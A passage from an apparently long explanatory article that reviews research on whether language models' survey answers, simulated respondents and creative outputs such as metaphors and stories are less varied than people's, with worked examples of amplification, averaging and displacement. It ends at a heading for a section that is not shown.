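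In this example, the preference comes from pretraining. The base model reproduces its training text in proportion, and the tuned model does the same for just one part of that text. Researchers who prompt the base model plainly will therefore see a collapse during tuning, although they would find the preference already present in the base model if they prompted it with a chatbot's opening.

Selecting one kind of text probably explains only part of the Olmo 3 results. Instruct already wrote helpful replies when preference optimisation began, yet it lost 23 points. Sharpening or small differences in reward are more plausible causes of that loss. Instruct partly recovered when it trained on a broader set of examples, which also shows that pretraining does not fix the range of helpful replies. Some of the base model's latent preferences may come from chatbot text in its training data.

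The evidence therefore supports different parts of the first two views. The artificial languages show that next-token training can be compared exactly with its data, but they contain nothing like an explanation or an opinion. The Olmo 3 study shows when a realistic model's answers converge, but it measures their change from the base model, not their distance from the training text. The metaphor tests show that some preferences exist before tuning, but not that they depend on how often anything appears in the corpus.

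### An experiment that would separate the causes

A controlled pretraining experiment could combine the strengths of these designs. Researchers would invent an event, such as the fall of a fictional city, and write many passages that each attribute it to one of three causes. They would add these passages to a pretraining corpus collected before chatbots spread. Among the passages written as essays, 60% might give a flood as the cause, 30% a war and 10% a plague. Among those written as question-and-answer pages, 30% might give a flood, 60% a war and 10% a plague.

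After pretraining, the model should reproduce the proportions found in whichever kind of text the prompt resembles. If it already gives the flood much more than 60% in essays, pretraining has amplified the common answer. The researchers would then tune the model on requests that never mention the city. A shift to 30/60/10 would mean that tuning had made the model follow the question-and-answer pages without exaggerating their proportions. A shift to about 20/78/2, the result of squaring those probabilities and rescaling them to total 100%, would mean that tuning had also exaggerated the proportions. Testing again after preference optimisation and after reinforcement learning would show what each stage adds.

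Other versions of the experiment would test the remaining explanations. Swapping the proportions of the flood and the war would show whether the model's most frequent answer depends on how often it appears in the training text or whether, for example, floods make a more natural story. Using 100 passages in one version and 10,000 in another would test the effect of scarce examples. Each version would need several training runs, because a single model's most frequent answer could be due to chance.

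Skobelev and colleagues provide a way to divide the result for preference training. Let p be the proportions among people, π* the distribution at which the training aims, and π̂ the model that comes out of it. Then

average C(π̂) − C(p) = [average C(π̂) − C(π*)] + [C(π*) − C(p)].

The first bracket covers errors in training, which more data can reduce under suitable conditions. The second covers the change caused by the training objective. Suppose people's answers and the reference model's answers both split 60/30/10 across three options, and the training target is proportional to the squares of those probabilities. The collision probability then rises from 0.46 to 0.65, and more preference data of the same kind would not remove this 0.19 increase.

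The main obstacle is cost, since the experiment needs dozens of pretraining runs. Using small models would make it affordable, but they may need more passages than large models to learn a rare cause. They would then appear to favour the common cause more than large models do.

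## How models' answers compare with the spread of human opinion

Nobody can count how often each opinion occurs in a model's training text, but surveys measure how common each one is among people. Because a survey puts a fixed question to a known sample, a researcher can put the same question to a model and compare the two distributions of answers. The comparison can show that a model exaggerates the majority's opinion or favours a different one, but it cannot by itself show which stage of training is responsible, or whether the model is reproducing the mix of opinions in web text, which some people write far more of than others.

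### Four ways to obtain a distribution of answers

The most direct method is to read the model's probabilities. The researcher presents a question with lettered options and records the probability of each letter as the next token. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They prompted text-davinci-003 to answer as a Democrat and asked how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence. The natural logarithms of the probabilities were −0.6 for "a great deal", −0.8 for "a fair amount", −13.4 for "not too much" and −14.8 for "not at all". Taking exponentials and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives 55% and 45% for the first two answers, and about two in a million for the other two combined.

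Another method is to ask the question many times and count the answers. If the answer is a single token and the temperature is 1, the counts follow the model's probabilities, apart from chance error. With 100 samples and a true share of 70%, that error is typically about five percentage points. The two methods give different results when the model writes out its reasoning first. After two sentences in favour of closing a street to cars, "yes" is almost certain to come next, even if the model could easily have begun with two sentences against it. The researcher therefore has to sample many complete replies to see how the model's answers vary.

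In the persona method, the researcher describes a person, asks the model to answer as that person would, and repeats this with many descriptions. The results are called synthetic respondents, or silicon samples. Most of the spread in their answers has to come from differences between the descriptions, particularly if the model answers only once per description at a low temperature.

The researcher can also ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option. Its answer draws on whatever it has learned about public opinion, possibly including the published results of the same poll. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto reported in 2024 that language models describe a group's distribution of opinion more accurately than they simulate it.

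These methods give different results partly because each gives the model a different task. Suppose a model has learned that 70% of residents want to close a street. If someone asks it for the percentage, it can answer 70%. If someone asks it to play 1,000 residents about whom it knows nothing relevant, "yes" is the best guess for each of them. A model that always makes the best guess will therefore produce 1,000 supporters and fail to reproduce the spread of opinion, even though it has learned the percentage.

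Models' survey answers also shift with the wording of the question and the order of the options, according to work by Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cited in slides from a talk at the National Academies. A model that tends to pick option A will appear to hold whichever opinion is listed first. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompt templates and a different order of options to check for this, and report that their results held.

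### OpinionQA

Much of this research builds on a study by Santurkar and colleagues. They compiled OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls in the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, on subjects from abortion to automation. Each poll had thousands of respondents, so the researchers could compute a distribution of answers for the US public and for each of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over. They compared these distributions with the probabilities that nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs assigned to the answer options. The models ranged from 350 million to 178 billion parameters.

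The researchers' alignment score is one minus the rescaled Wasserstein distance, averaged over the questions. They left out refusals and rescaled the remaining probabilities, so a model that refuses 98% of the time is scored only on the other 2%. They compared refusal rates separately.

On most topics, the models' answers differed from those of the US public about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change differ from each other. Models tuned on human feedback matched the public less well than base models did. The base models were closest to people with low incomes and moderate to conservative views, while the feedback-tuned models were closest to liberal, educated and wealthy people. Every model poorly matched some groups, including Mormons, widowed people and those aged 65 and over.

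The tuned models resemble different groups of people than the base models do, which suggests that post-training shifted which opinions the models favour. If it had only sharpened the base models' probabilities, the tuned models would have favoured the same opinions more strongly. This is not a direct before-and-after comparison, however, because some of the tuned models were not trained from the base models in the study.

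Some answers had also become nearly unanimous. Text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which Santurkar and colleagues describe as expressing only the dominant viewpoint of certain groups. This is amplification compared with Democrats' opinions, but compared with the whole public's it is displacement unless most Americans approved of Biden at the time of the poll. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 generally gave liberal answers, but their answers about religion were conservative. Telling a model which group to answer for usually brought its answers closer to that group's, but only modestly.

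The alignment score needs some care as a measure of spread. Imagine a question with four ordered options, on which people divide 40/30/20/10.

| Model's answers | Alignment score |
|---|---|
| People's proportions squared and rescaled: 53/30/13/3 | 0.89 |
| Random: 25% on each option | 0.83 |
| 100% on the second option | 0.73 |
| 100% on the most common option | 0.67 |

Random answers score well here, as they did on the five-point question, and clear amplification scores even better. A model that gives only one answer scores higher with the second option than with the most common one, because the second option is nearer the middle of people's answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* applies the same kind of score to opinion around the world, and a model can score high there too when its answers have too little spread.

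### Why a matching average is weak evidence

All nine models that Santurkar and colleagues tested are long out of date. Interest has also moved from the opinions a model gives by default to whether it can answer as particular people would, and Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) report that start-ups have raised millions of dollars to produce synthetic marketing surveys.

Bisbee and colleagues (2024) ran an early and influential test of such stand-ins in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*. They had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo answer as real respondents to the American National Election Study, based on each person's demographic and political characteristics. The questions were about how warmly the person felt toward various social and political groups. The model's average ratings were close to the real ones, but its ratings varied less than people's. Small changes to the prompt altered the distribution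 of ratings, and the same prompt gave different results over three months.

The links between people's characteristics and their opinions were also often wrong in the synthetic data. A researcher using it to study how age relates to feelings about the police, for example, could have reached a false conclusion even though the overall averages were right. Kennedy and colleagues note that later research has nevertheless tended to cite the study as an example of how well language models can do.

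A model can match the average human rating without giving any rating that people gave. In the earlier example, 60% of people rate a policy 1 and 40% rate it 5, so the mean is 2.6. A model that answers 2 in 40% of cases and 3 in 60% has the same mean, but nobody chose 2 or 3. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 3.84 for the people and 0.24 for the model.

If 70% of people say yes to a yes-or-no question, a model that also says yes 70% of the time has matched the whole distribution, because the share of yes answers determines the share of no answers. Accurate percentages on such questions are therefore much better evidence that a model reproduces the spread of opinion than accurate means on a rating scale are, at least for the population as a whole.

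Models' inflation forecasts can vary far less than people's. According to *LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026), Dalloul and Pfeifer compared five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with three American surveys of expectations. The models came within one percentage point of the mean forecast. But between 44% and 70% of the human answers were more than three points from the most common answer, and almost none of the models' answers were. Households' forecasts usually include some very high numbers, which pull the mean above the most common answer. The models' clustering near the mean is therefore probably partly averaging, though the mean and the most common answer may be close enough that some of it is amplification.

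### Pew's test of digital twins

The main current evidence on American public opinion comes from the Pew Research Center. In September 2026, its *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al.) tested whether data from digital twins could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. Toubia (2025) describes a digital twin as a language model given rich information about one person so that it mimics that person's behaviour. This method is more ambitious than the usual persona, which consists mainly of demographic facts such as age, sex and region.

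Smith and colleagues conclude that the twins estimate public opinion poorly. The twins made errors especially often for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, the part of the study that compares overall results, the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

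A nearly universal answer could result from amplification or displacement, and in both cases all other opinions almost vanish. The exaggerated differences between groups suggest amplification within groups, where the twins give a group's typical answer more often than its members do. But these differences could also come from a stereotype that was never the group's most common opinion.

The poor results for Republicans are consistent with the liberal shift that Santurkar and colleagues found in the feedback-tuned models of 2022 and 2023. They also match earlier studies that the Pew Research Center summarised in a question-and-answer page in May 2026. According to Pew, those studies found that AI estimates stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate how much people disagree with one another.

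It may seem odd that models exaggerate the differences between groups and yet understate disagreement. The explanation is that most disagreement is usually within groups. For two groups of equal size,

total variance = average variance within the groups + variance of the two group means.

The table gives an invented example on a five-point scale. The synthetic members of each group all give the same answer.

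| | Mean, group A | Mean, group B | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Synthetic respondents | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gap between the groups has grown from one point to two, while the total variance has fallen by 43%. The overall mean is 3 in both rows, so a researcher who checked only the mean would find no error.

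Even on a yes-or-no question, a model can come close to the overall percentage while misrepresenting the groups within it. Suppose the public consists of two equal-sized groups, and 70% of group A and 40% of group B favour a policy. Overall support is then 55%. A model that answers yes for everyone in A and no for everyone in B gives 50%, which is only five points off overall but 30 points off for A and 40 for B.

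### Group errors and missing "don't knows"

*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, reports the errors from a simpler test. Personas built from demographic information were off by about 15 points on average for Hispanic and Black respondents, and by as much as 30 points for small subgroups. Some of the 30 points may be noise in the real survey, since a subgroup of 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 points, but a consistent error of 15 points is harder to explain as noise.

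The model also gave approving answers for about 20% of the real people who disapproved of President Trump. Such errors would not distort the total if an equal number of mistakes in the other direction cancelled them out, but they matter to anyone who wants to know which kinds of people hold an opinion.

One of Verasight's questions asked whether to limit local zoning rules so builders could add more homes, or to leave the rules unchanged. The model reversed which position led, which is displacement. It also exaggerated support for both positions, because almost none of its synthetic respondents said "don't know". If 40% of people choose one side, 35% choose the other and 25% don't know, dropping the last group and rescaling gives 53% and 47%. The public then looks more decided than it is, even if the balance between the two sides is right.

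Chatbots in particular are likely to give too few "don't know" answers, because their developers train them to be useful and correct. An accurate synthetic sample has to include people who have not heard of the issue, misremember a fact or have no view. In the Pew study, Smith and colleagues treat certainty and factual knowledge as a separate subject, alongside questions about current events and differences between AI models.

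Both organisations have a stake in the outcome. Verasight would lose business if synthetic surveys worked, and Pew holds that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public. But academic researchers without an obvious commercial interest have also found too little variation in models' answers.

### Noodle purchases in Korea

A model might do well on a published survey because it saw the results during training. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using an unpublished experiment from 2010. In it, 52 people in their twenties in Korea imagined a week's grocery shopping under 12 different promotions for instant noodles. For each promotion, they said whether they would buy any noodles, which of three brands they would choose and how many packs. The researchers gave ten models the same tasks, along with profiles of the respondents. The answers are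 choices rather than opinions, but their spread can be measured directly on three kinds of question.

The researchers also compared the models with two simple predictors made from the human data. One ignores the promotions and gives the human answers pooled across all 12. The other gives the human mean for each promotion, with no variation around it. The table shows the results for the number of packs. The Wasserstein distance is the average number of packs by which answers would have to change to match people's.

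| Predictor | Error in the mean (packs) | Wasserstein distance (packs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled human answers | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.73 | 1.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.90 | 1.97 |
| Correct mean, no variation | 0 | 2.67 |

None of the ten models came as close to people's answers as the pooled answers did, and two were further away than the predictor with no variation. Moon and colleagues attribute this to a collapse in the spread of the models' answers. The evidence for this is strongest for Qwen3-VL-8B, which had the most accurate means of any model but was still 1.81 packs from the human distribution.

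The evidence is weaker for the other two models in the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is never smaller than the difference between their means, so errors in the mean could account for almost all of the distance for these models. Their spread may well also have been too narrow, but these numbers do not show it. Distinguishing averaging from amplification would also require knowing whether the quantities the models gave most often were the ones people gave most often.

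The pooled answers were also an unusually strong baseline. They came from the same respondents whose answers they were used to predict, and the promotions changed people's behaviour only modestly, so ignoring the promotions reduced accuracy only slightly.

The models amplify the common answer more clearly, though only slightly, when the choice is whether to buy at all. People chose to buy in about 95% of cases, and four of the models chose to buy every time. The error is only about five points, but it leaves out everyone who would not have bought noodles. It also hides any effect of the promotions on this choice, because these models buy whatever the promotion is.

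Brand choice was the exception. About 8% of the answers from the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, would have had to change to match people's choices. The figure was 27% for the pooled human answers and 36% for a predictor that always named the most popular brand under each promotion. The model therefore came close to proportional reproduction. But the researchers had supplied much of the variation that the models reproduced, because the prompts included each respondent's own brand preferences, for example 50% for one brand, 30% for another and 20% for the third. The profiles also gave each person's weekly noodle consumption, but the models were less successful on the number of packs.

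The form of the prompt also affected the results. Moon and colleagues measured the overall mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a variant of KL divergence that treats both distributions alike and is always finite. The mismatch was 0.264 when the models answered directly, 0.286 when they first reasoned freely and 0.290 when they reasoned in a set structure. The researchers suggest that reasoning commits a model to one justification and so narrows its possible answers. Presenting the same profile as structured data instead of prose made a larger difference, lowering the mismatch from 0.283 to 0.237.

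### Predictions made before the survey

An even stricter safeguard against memorised results is to make the predictions before anyone has answered the questions. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, did this with the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of Baltimore City and the surrounding county. They gave GPT-4.1 the demographic profiles of 1,271 people from the 2025 survey and each person's answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions that were new in 2026. The researchers registered its predictions in July 2026, before 1,161 residents answered the same questions.

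The model predicted averages fairly well. Its median error was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 14 of its 22 predicted means were within 0.10 of the real ones. When the questions were ranked by mean, the correlation between the predicted and real rankings was 0.71, where 1 would be the correct order and 0 no relationship. Two statistical predictions from the 2025 answers had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.19. The model cannot have been recalling the results, because nobody had yet answered the new questions.

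The model predicted variation less well. The average variance was 0.06 among the synthetic respondents and 0.10 among people, which corresponds to standard deviations of roughly 1.0 and 1.3 points on a five-point scale. The model was also poor at predicting which questions would divide people most. Its ranking of the questions had a correlation of 0.31 with the human ranking, below the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Two random halves of the real respondents agreed on the ranking with a correlation of 0.92, so an unreliable human ranking does not explain the model's poor result. Fine-tuning on earlier survey answers improved the model's ranking but still left the variance too low.

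Some of the missing variance may come from the sampling setting. Bafna and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and one set of answers per person. If the model gives a certain kind of person a 70% chance of answering "yes" and a 30% chance of answering "no", a temperature of 0.3 changes these to 94% and 6%. The variance among people of that kind then falls from 0.21 to 0.05, even if the model's original probabilities were exactly right. Repeating the test at a temperature of 1 would show how much of the missing variance comes from the model itself.

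Despite their low variance, the synthetic respondents also did not always settle on people's most common answer. When the survey asked whether residents had opened their windows in the past 24 hours, 64% of the synthetic respondents said yes, but only 37.5% of the real ones did. The model's answers were displaced from people's even though the question concerned an everyday habit, where political leanings probably matter little. The model also greatly overestimated how often people walk. Its average answer corresponded to a few times a week, while the real average corresponded to a few times in the past month.

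The model predicted differences between groups better than Pew's findings might suggest. Its ranking of the questions by the gap between city and county residents correlated at 0.88 with the real ranking, about as high as the agreement between two halves of the human sample. The correlation was 0.68 for the gap between Black and White residents and 0.57 for the gap between unemployed people and those working full time. These results do not contradict Pew's finding of exaggeration, because a model can rank the gaps correctly while making all of them too large.

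The model did not exaggerate every difference between groups. City residents kept their windows open 0.41 standard deviations longer than county residents, but the model predicted a gap of only 0.07. It also predicted that Black residents would keep their windows open for 0.41 standard deviations less time than White residents, but the real difference was small and in the opposite direction. Bafna and colleagues suggest that access to air conditioning may be one reason.

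The model's ranking of the gaps between conservatives and liberals barely correlated with the human ranking (0.08). This is weak evidence of political bias, because the two groups hardly differed on questions about windows, shops and travel. Even the rankings from two halves of the human sample correlated at only 0.35.

### Accurate individuals and a narrow population

Bafna and colleagues cite several other successes. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues used personas to reproduce the distribution of political attitudes and votes across subgroups. In 2024, Park and colleagues built synthetic respondents from long interviews. These predicted the interviewees' answers almost as accurately as the interviewees repeated their own answers two weeks later. Models have also predicted the direction and relative size of effects in survey experiments, though they overestimated how large the effects were.

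Synthetic data can also be useful when only an average matters. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic surveys of 14 races missed the margin between the two main candidates by 8.3 points, on a measure that gives extra weight to large errors, while averages of real polls from the same day missed it by 6.4. The synthetic surveys were less accurate but not useless, and 14 races are too few to measure the difference precisely.

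Success at predicting individuals is evidence that a model has learned which opinions go together, but it does not establish that the simulated population has the right spread of opinion. If 70% of people would answer "yes" to a question and nothing in their profiles helps to identify them, a model that always answers "yes" is right about more individuals than one that answers "yes" 70% of the time. Developers who select or train synthetic respondents for accuracy about individuals may therefore narrow the population's range of opinion. Richer profiles can reduce this conflict by making more of the differences between people predictable, but Verasight found that adding information does not reliably help.

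## Whether models' open-ended answers are narrower than people's

Requests for a metaphor, a story or a slogan have no fixed list of answers, unlike survey questions, so researchers must first decide when two answers count as the same. The best-known study of such requests found that chatbots give very similar answers, but it had no human answers for comparison.

### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, started from messages that real users had sent to GPT-4 and used GPT-4o to pick out the requests that allow many good answers. This left 26,070 open-ended queries. More than half ask for creative content, and almost a quarter ask for an explanation of a concept. They then gave 100 of these queries to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers per query from each model, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. The main results cover 25 of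 the models.

The 50 answers a model gave to the same query had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Randomly paired answers to different queries had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2.

Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same query ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise a collection of iPhone cases, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or training on other models' output could explain the overlap, but they did not test either cause.

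The paper's most prominent example is a request for a metaphor about time. The researchers compressed the embeddings of 1,250 answers into two dimensions and plotted them. They reported just two clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

### Metaphors about time

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the request with 15 mostly newer models and collected 750 answers. They had a language model read each answer and record its metaphors for time, rather than relying on a plot. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares total more than 100% because some answers contained several metaphors.

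Jiang and colleagues also shared 2,150 answers from their own study, generated by 43 models. A river appeared in 90.2% of them, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. One image was therefore very common and many were rare, with no second large cluster. The plot was a poor guide because two dimensions capture little of the variation between embeddings. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, two dimensions captured 25% to 41% of that variation, depending on the topic and the embedding program.

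This corrects the description of the clusters but does not make the models look more varied. Among the 617 new answers that committed to a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. The effective number of metaphors was 1.86, slightly below the 2 that two equally common metaphors would give.

Time is an extreme topic, however. Schaeffer and colleagues chose 12 topics in advance, including love, travel and the internet, and each model's metaphors were most alike for time. Across the 12 topics, the most common idea made up 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. That is still a high share for 15 models from three companies, but far below 80% or 90%.

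The river's popularity also doesn't show that models exaggerate how common an answer is. The image goes back at least to Heraclitus, and people may choose it as often as models do (80.5%). The comparison may also depend on which people are asked, since Jiang and colleagues describe the river as a Western-centric metaphor.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts in a small online pilot. They suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions, so they did not use them.

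### Why a similarity score needs a baseline

Any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than answers to different questions, whoever writes them, because they share a subject, much of their vocabulary and often a format. The 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to different questions is therefore a poor baseline for judging a score above 0.8. It comes from comparing, for example, a blurb for an invented religion with an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen.

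Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same query, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used Jiang and colleagues' shared answers and the same embedding program. When an algorithm grouped the answers to 50 queries by their embeddings, pairs from different groups had a median similarity of 0.72. When a language model instead labelled the answers to 15 queries by main idea, pairs with different ideas had a median of 0.70.

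A simplified example shows how this affects an average. Suppose that two metaphors about time score 0.90 if they use the same image and 0.70 if they don't, and that some of a group's answers use a river while each of the others uses a different image.

| Answers that use the river | Pairs that share an image | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 9% | 0.72 |
| 80% | 64% | 0.83 |
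| All | 100% | 0.90 |

A group of answers in which no two share an image still scores 0.70, far above the 0.1 to 0.2 for unrelated answers. A model that answers "river" 80% of the time scores 0.83. If people also answer "river" 80% of the time, they score 0.83 too, and the model has copied them faithfully. If people give that answer 30% of the time, they score 0.72, and the model has greatly amplified a common image. The model's score is the same in both cases, so the human score is needed to distinguish them. Even comparing the two scores would not reveal displacement, in which the model favors a different image from the one people favor, because people who answer "thief" 80% of the time would also score 0.83.

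The real scores overlap more than those in the example. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas passed the 0.8 threshold, depending on the method. Jiang and colleagues reported two to three times that share, 61.2% of pairs, in a test using a sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the convergence is real but say it is smaller than the original comparison made it appear.

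The ratio of two to three is only approximate. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61.2% as a share of pairs, but the chart it comes from seems to classify queries by their average similarity, which would make it a share of queries. The score for different ideas is also not an estimate of how similar people's answers would be. People repeat each other's ideas, which would raise their score, but they may vary more in style and length than chatbots, which would lower it.

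The similarity between models is even harder to interpret. At the low end of the range, two models' answers had an average similarity of 0.71, about the same as two answers with different ideas. Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each query and found that they came from about eight of the 25 models. That number would be one if models never resembled one another, and about 22 if they were indistinguishable. Nobody knows what it would be for 25 human writers.

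Jiang and colleagues also concluded that developers need to address the problem in training, partly because the sampling method meant to increase variety left most answers alike. Schaeffer and colleagues object that Jiang's paper gives no evidence that any change in training would help. They add that simply rewording the prompt made answers more varied.

### Metaphors by people and simulated people

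For *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) collected metaphors from people, with some protection against AI use. In March 2026, they recruited 644 writers online, about half of them native English speakers. Each wrote metaphors for the most boring class they had attended, the most disgusting thing they had eaten or drunk, the worst film or programme they had seen and the messiest room they had lived in.

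About a third of the writers had to work without AI. The survey page warned them the first time they switched to another tab or window and ended the session the second time, which removed 24 sessions. Some of them could still have used a chatbot on a phone, but that would probably have made the human metaphors more alike, so the study would understate the gap between people and models.

The researchers then gave three models facts about each participant, such as age, education, first language and politics, and had them write metaphors in that person's role. They scored each metaphor by its similarity to the average embedding of the others on the same topic, so a lower score means a more varied group.

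| Source of the metaphors | Similarity to the group's average |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 0.41 |
| People who received suggested metaphors from GPT-4o | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.70 |

Every simulated group gave a narrower range of answers than every human group, including the people who had received ideas from GPT-4o. The gap shrank but remained when some of the simulated non-native speakers wrote in their first language and then translated their answers. Claude's score fell to 0.53.

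Dong and Yakura subtract each score from 1 and conclude that Claude reached 75.3% of the diversity of people without AI. The percentage depends on the measure. The average similarity between two metaphors in a group is roughly the square of the group's score, which gives 0.17 for people and 0.31 for Claude. Subtracting these similarities from 1 instead puts Claude at about 83% of people's diversity. Neither the scores nor the similarities are comparable with Jiang and colleagues' threshold of 0.8, because Dong and Yakura used a different embedding program.

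The task may also favour people because it asks about the writer's own life. The participants could draw on memories of hundreds of different classrooms, meals and bedrooms, while the models had only a list of background facts. Some of the gap may therefore come from the models having less to write about, rather than from a preference for common images. Asking for a metaphor about time would be a better test because it doesn't call for personal experience.

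### Stories from the same premise

Stories written from a supplied premise avoid much of this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) took 44 premises from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post premises and others reply with stories. Each premise had two suitable human stories of 200 to 300 words, and ten models wrote two stories for every premise. The two human stories had to be posted within 15 minutes of each other, which made it less likely that the second author had read the first story.

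The researchers compared stories in threes, asking which of two stories had a narrative more similar to that of a reference story. For the full comparison, GPT-5 broke each story down into themes, actions and outcomes, and an embedding program compared the results. This method agreed with human judges on 82% of a sample of 100 comparisons. Two human judges agreed with each other 86% of the time.

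If all the authors wrote equally varied stories of the same general kind, a story would be closer to a second story by the same author than to one by a different author about half the time. For most of the larger models, the second story by the same model was closer in 80% to 90% of comparisons. For people, treated as a single author, the figure was 30.8%, so a human story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's story about the same premise.

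Averaging could produce that result. Suppose that human stories lie evenly along a line from 0 to 10 and that a model always writes a story at 5. If we pick two human stories at random, the second will be closer to the first than the model's story is only 37.5% of the time. D K and Hatzel accordingly describe the leading models as converging on a generic "mean" narrative. But amplification could produce the same result if the most common human plot is also in the middle of the range.

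The pattern was different for a smaller model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which the researchers compared with people at three stages of its training. They used GPT-5 to judge which stories were more alike and kept only its most confident judgments. The Olmo stories closely resembled one another, but a human story was equally likely to be closer to another human story or to an Olmo story. The Olmo stories therefore covered a narrow range that was not at the center of the human stories, which suggests displacement.

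The human stories date from 2014 to 2024, so chatbots may have helped write some of the later ones. As with the metaphors, this would tend to hide a difference between people and models. Each story also had to have at least 100 upvotes, which could bias the comparison in either direction, because readers may reward originality or a familiar kind of twist.

D K and Hatzel also describe an earlier study by Xu and colleagues (2025), which used stories from the same forum and plot summaries from Wikipedia. It found that models may repeat plot elements when they continue the same story several times. Xu and colleagues examined segments of about 30 words, whereas D K and Hatzel compare whole narratives. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett (2025), in which models' creative answers tended to be alike even when each one scored well for creativity.

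### Shared wording and shared ideas

A chatbot that gives every answer the same format will score high on similarity even if its ideas vary. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, compared people and models on several measures, some less sensitive to format. The human answers were 87 very short stories, 3,047 unusual uses for five common objects, and 659 slogans for a new smartphone. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each prompt from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

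Their diversity ratio is

(1 − average similarity among the model's answers) / (1 − average similarity among people's answers).

A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers are as varied as people's. On a measure based on embeddings of the whole answers, all three models had ratios below 1 on all three tasks. The table compares some of these ratios with ratios from a measure chosen for the task.

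| Task and model | Whole answers | Task-specific measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, GPT-5.4 | 0.37 | 0.51 (plot summaries) |
| Stories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.59 (plot summaries) |
| Stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.45 | 0.52 (plot summaries) |
| Slogans, GPT-5.4 | 0.18 | 0.37 (words in common) |
| Unusual uses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.31 | 0.72 (same underlying use) |

The models were still narrower than people on the task-specific measures, but by less than in the embeddings. The difference was largest for unusual uses, where people's answers ranged from short phrases to full sentences. When the researchers counted only whether two answers named the same use, the ratio was 0.72 for Claude, 0.87 for GPT-5.4 and 0.94 for Gemini. Much of the gap in the embeddings for this task may therefore come from wording and format.

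However, when people rarely repeat each other, a model can repeat itself several times as often and still have a ratio close to 1. Suppose two people name the same use for a shoe 5% of the time. Gemini's ratio of 0.94 would then mean that two of its answers name the same use 11% of the time, about twice as often. For Claude, the figure would be 32%.

The risk that the human writers used AI differs between the tasks. The stories come from a collection published in 2018, before chatbots were common. The slogan writers were recent recruits from an online platform and could have consulted a chatbot, although they had only three minutes to write.

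Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, counted distinct answers instead of using similarity scores. They treated two answers as distinct if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so changing only the characters' names does not make a new story. A program trained on their own judgements made these decisions and agreed with people on 79% of test pairs.

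When answering the same prompt ten times, GPT-4o gave 2.9 distinct answers on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. In one example, GPT-4o was asked five times for the best car to buy in 2023 and recommended the same Toyota all five times. Because a chatbot advises millions of people, its answers are better compared with those of a group of people who each answer once than with one person's repeated answers. One person asked five times would probably also name the same car each time.

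For comparison, eight of the researchers wrote their own answers to 100 prompts. Their combined answers were more varied than those of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 2.0 Pro when each model answered the plain prompt eight times. The researchers regard this as a low estimate of human variety because they all worked or studied at the same institution. The estimate could instead be high, since they knew that the benchmark was about variety and may have avoided obvious answers. They are unlikely to have used AI, but eight researchers don't represent the public well.

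### Narrower around which answer?

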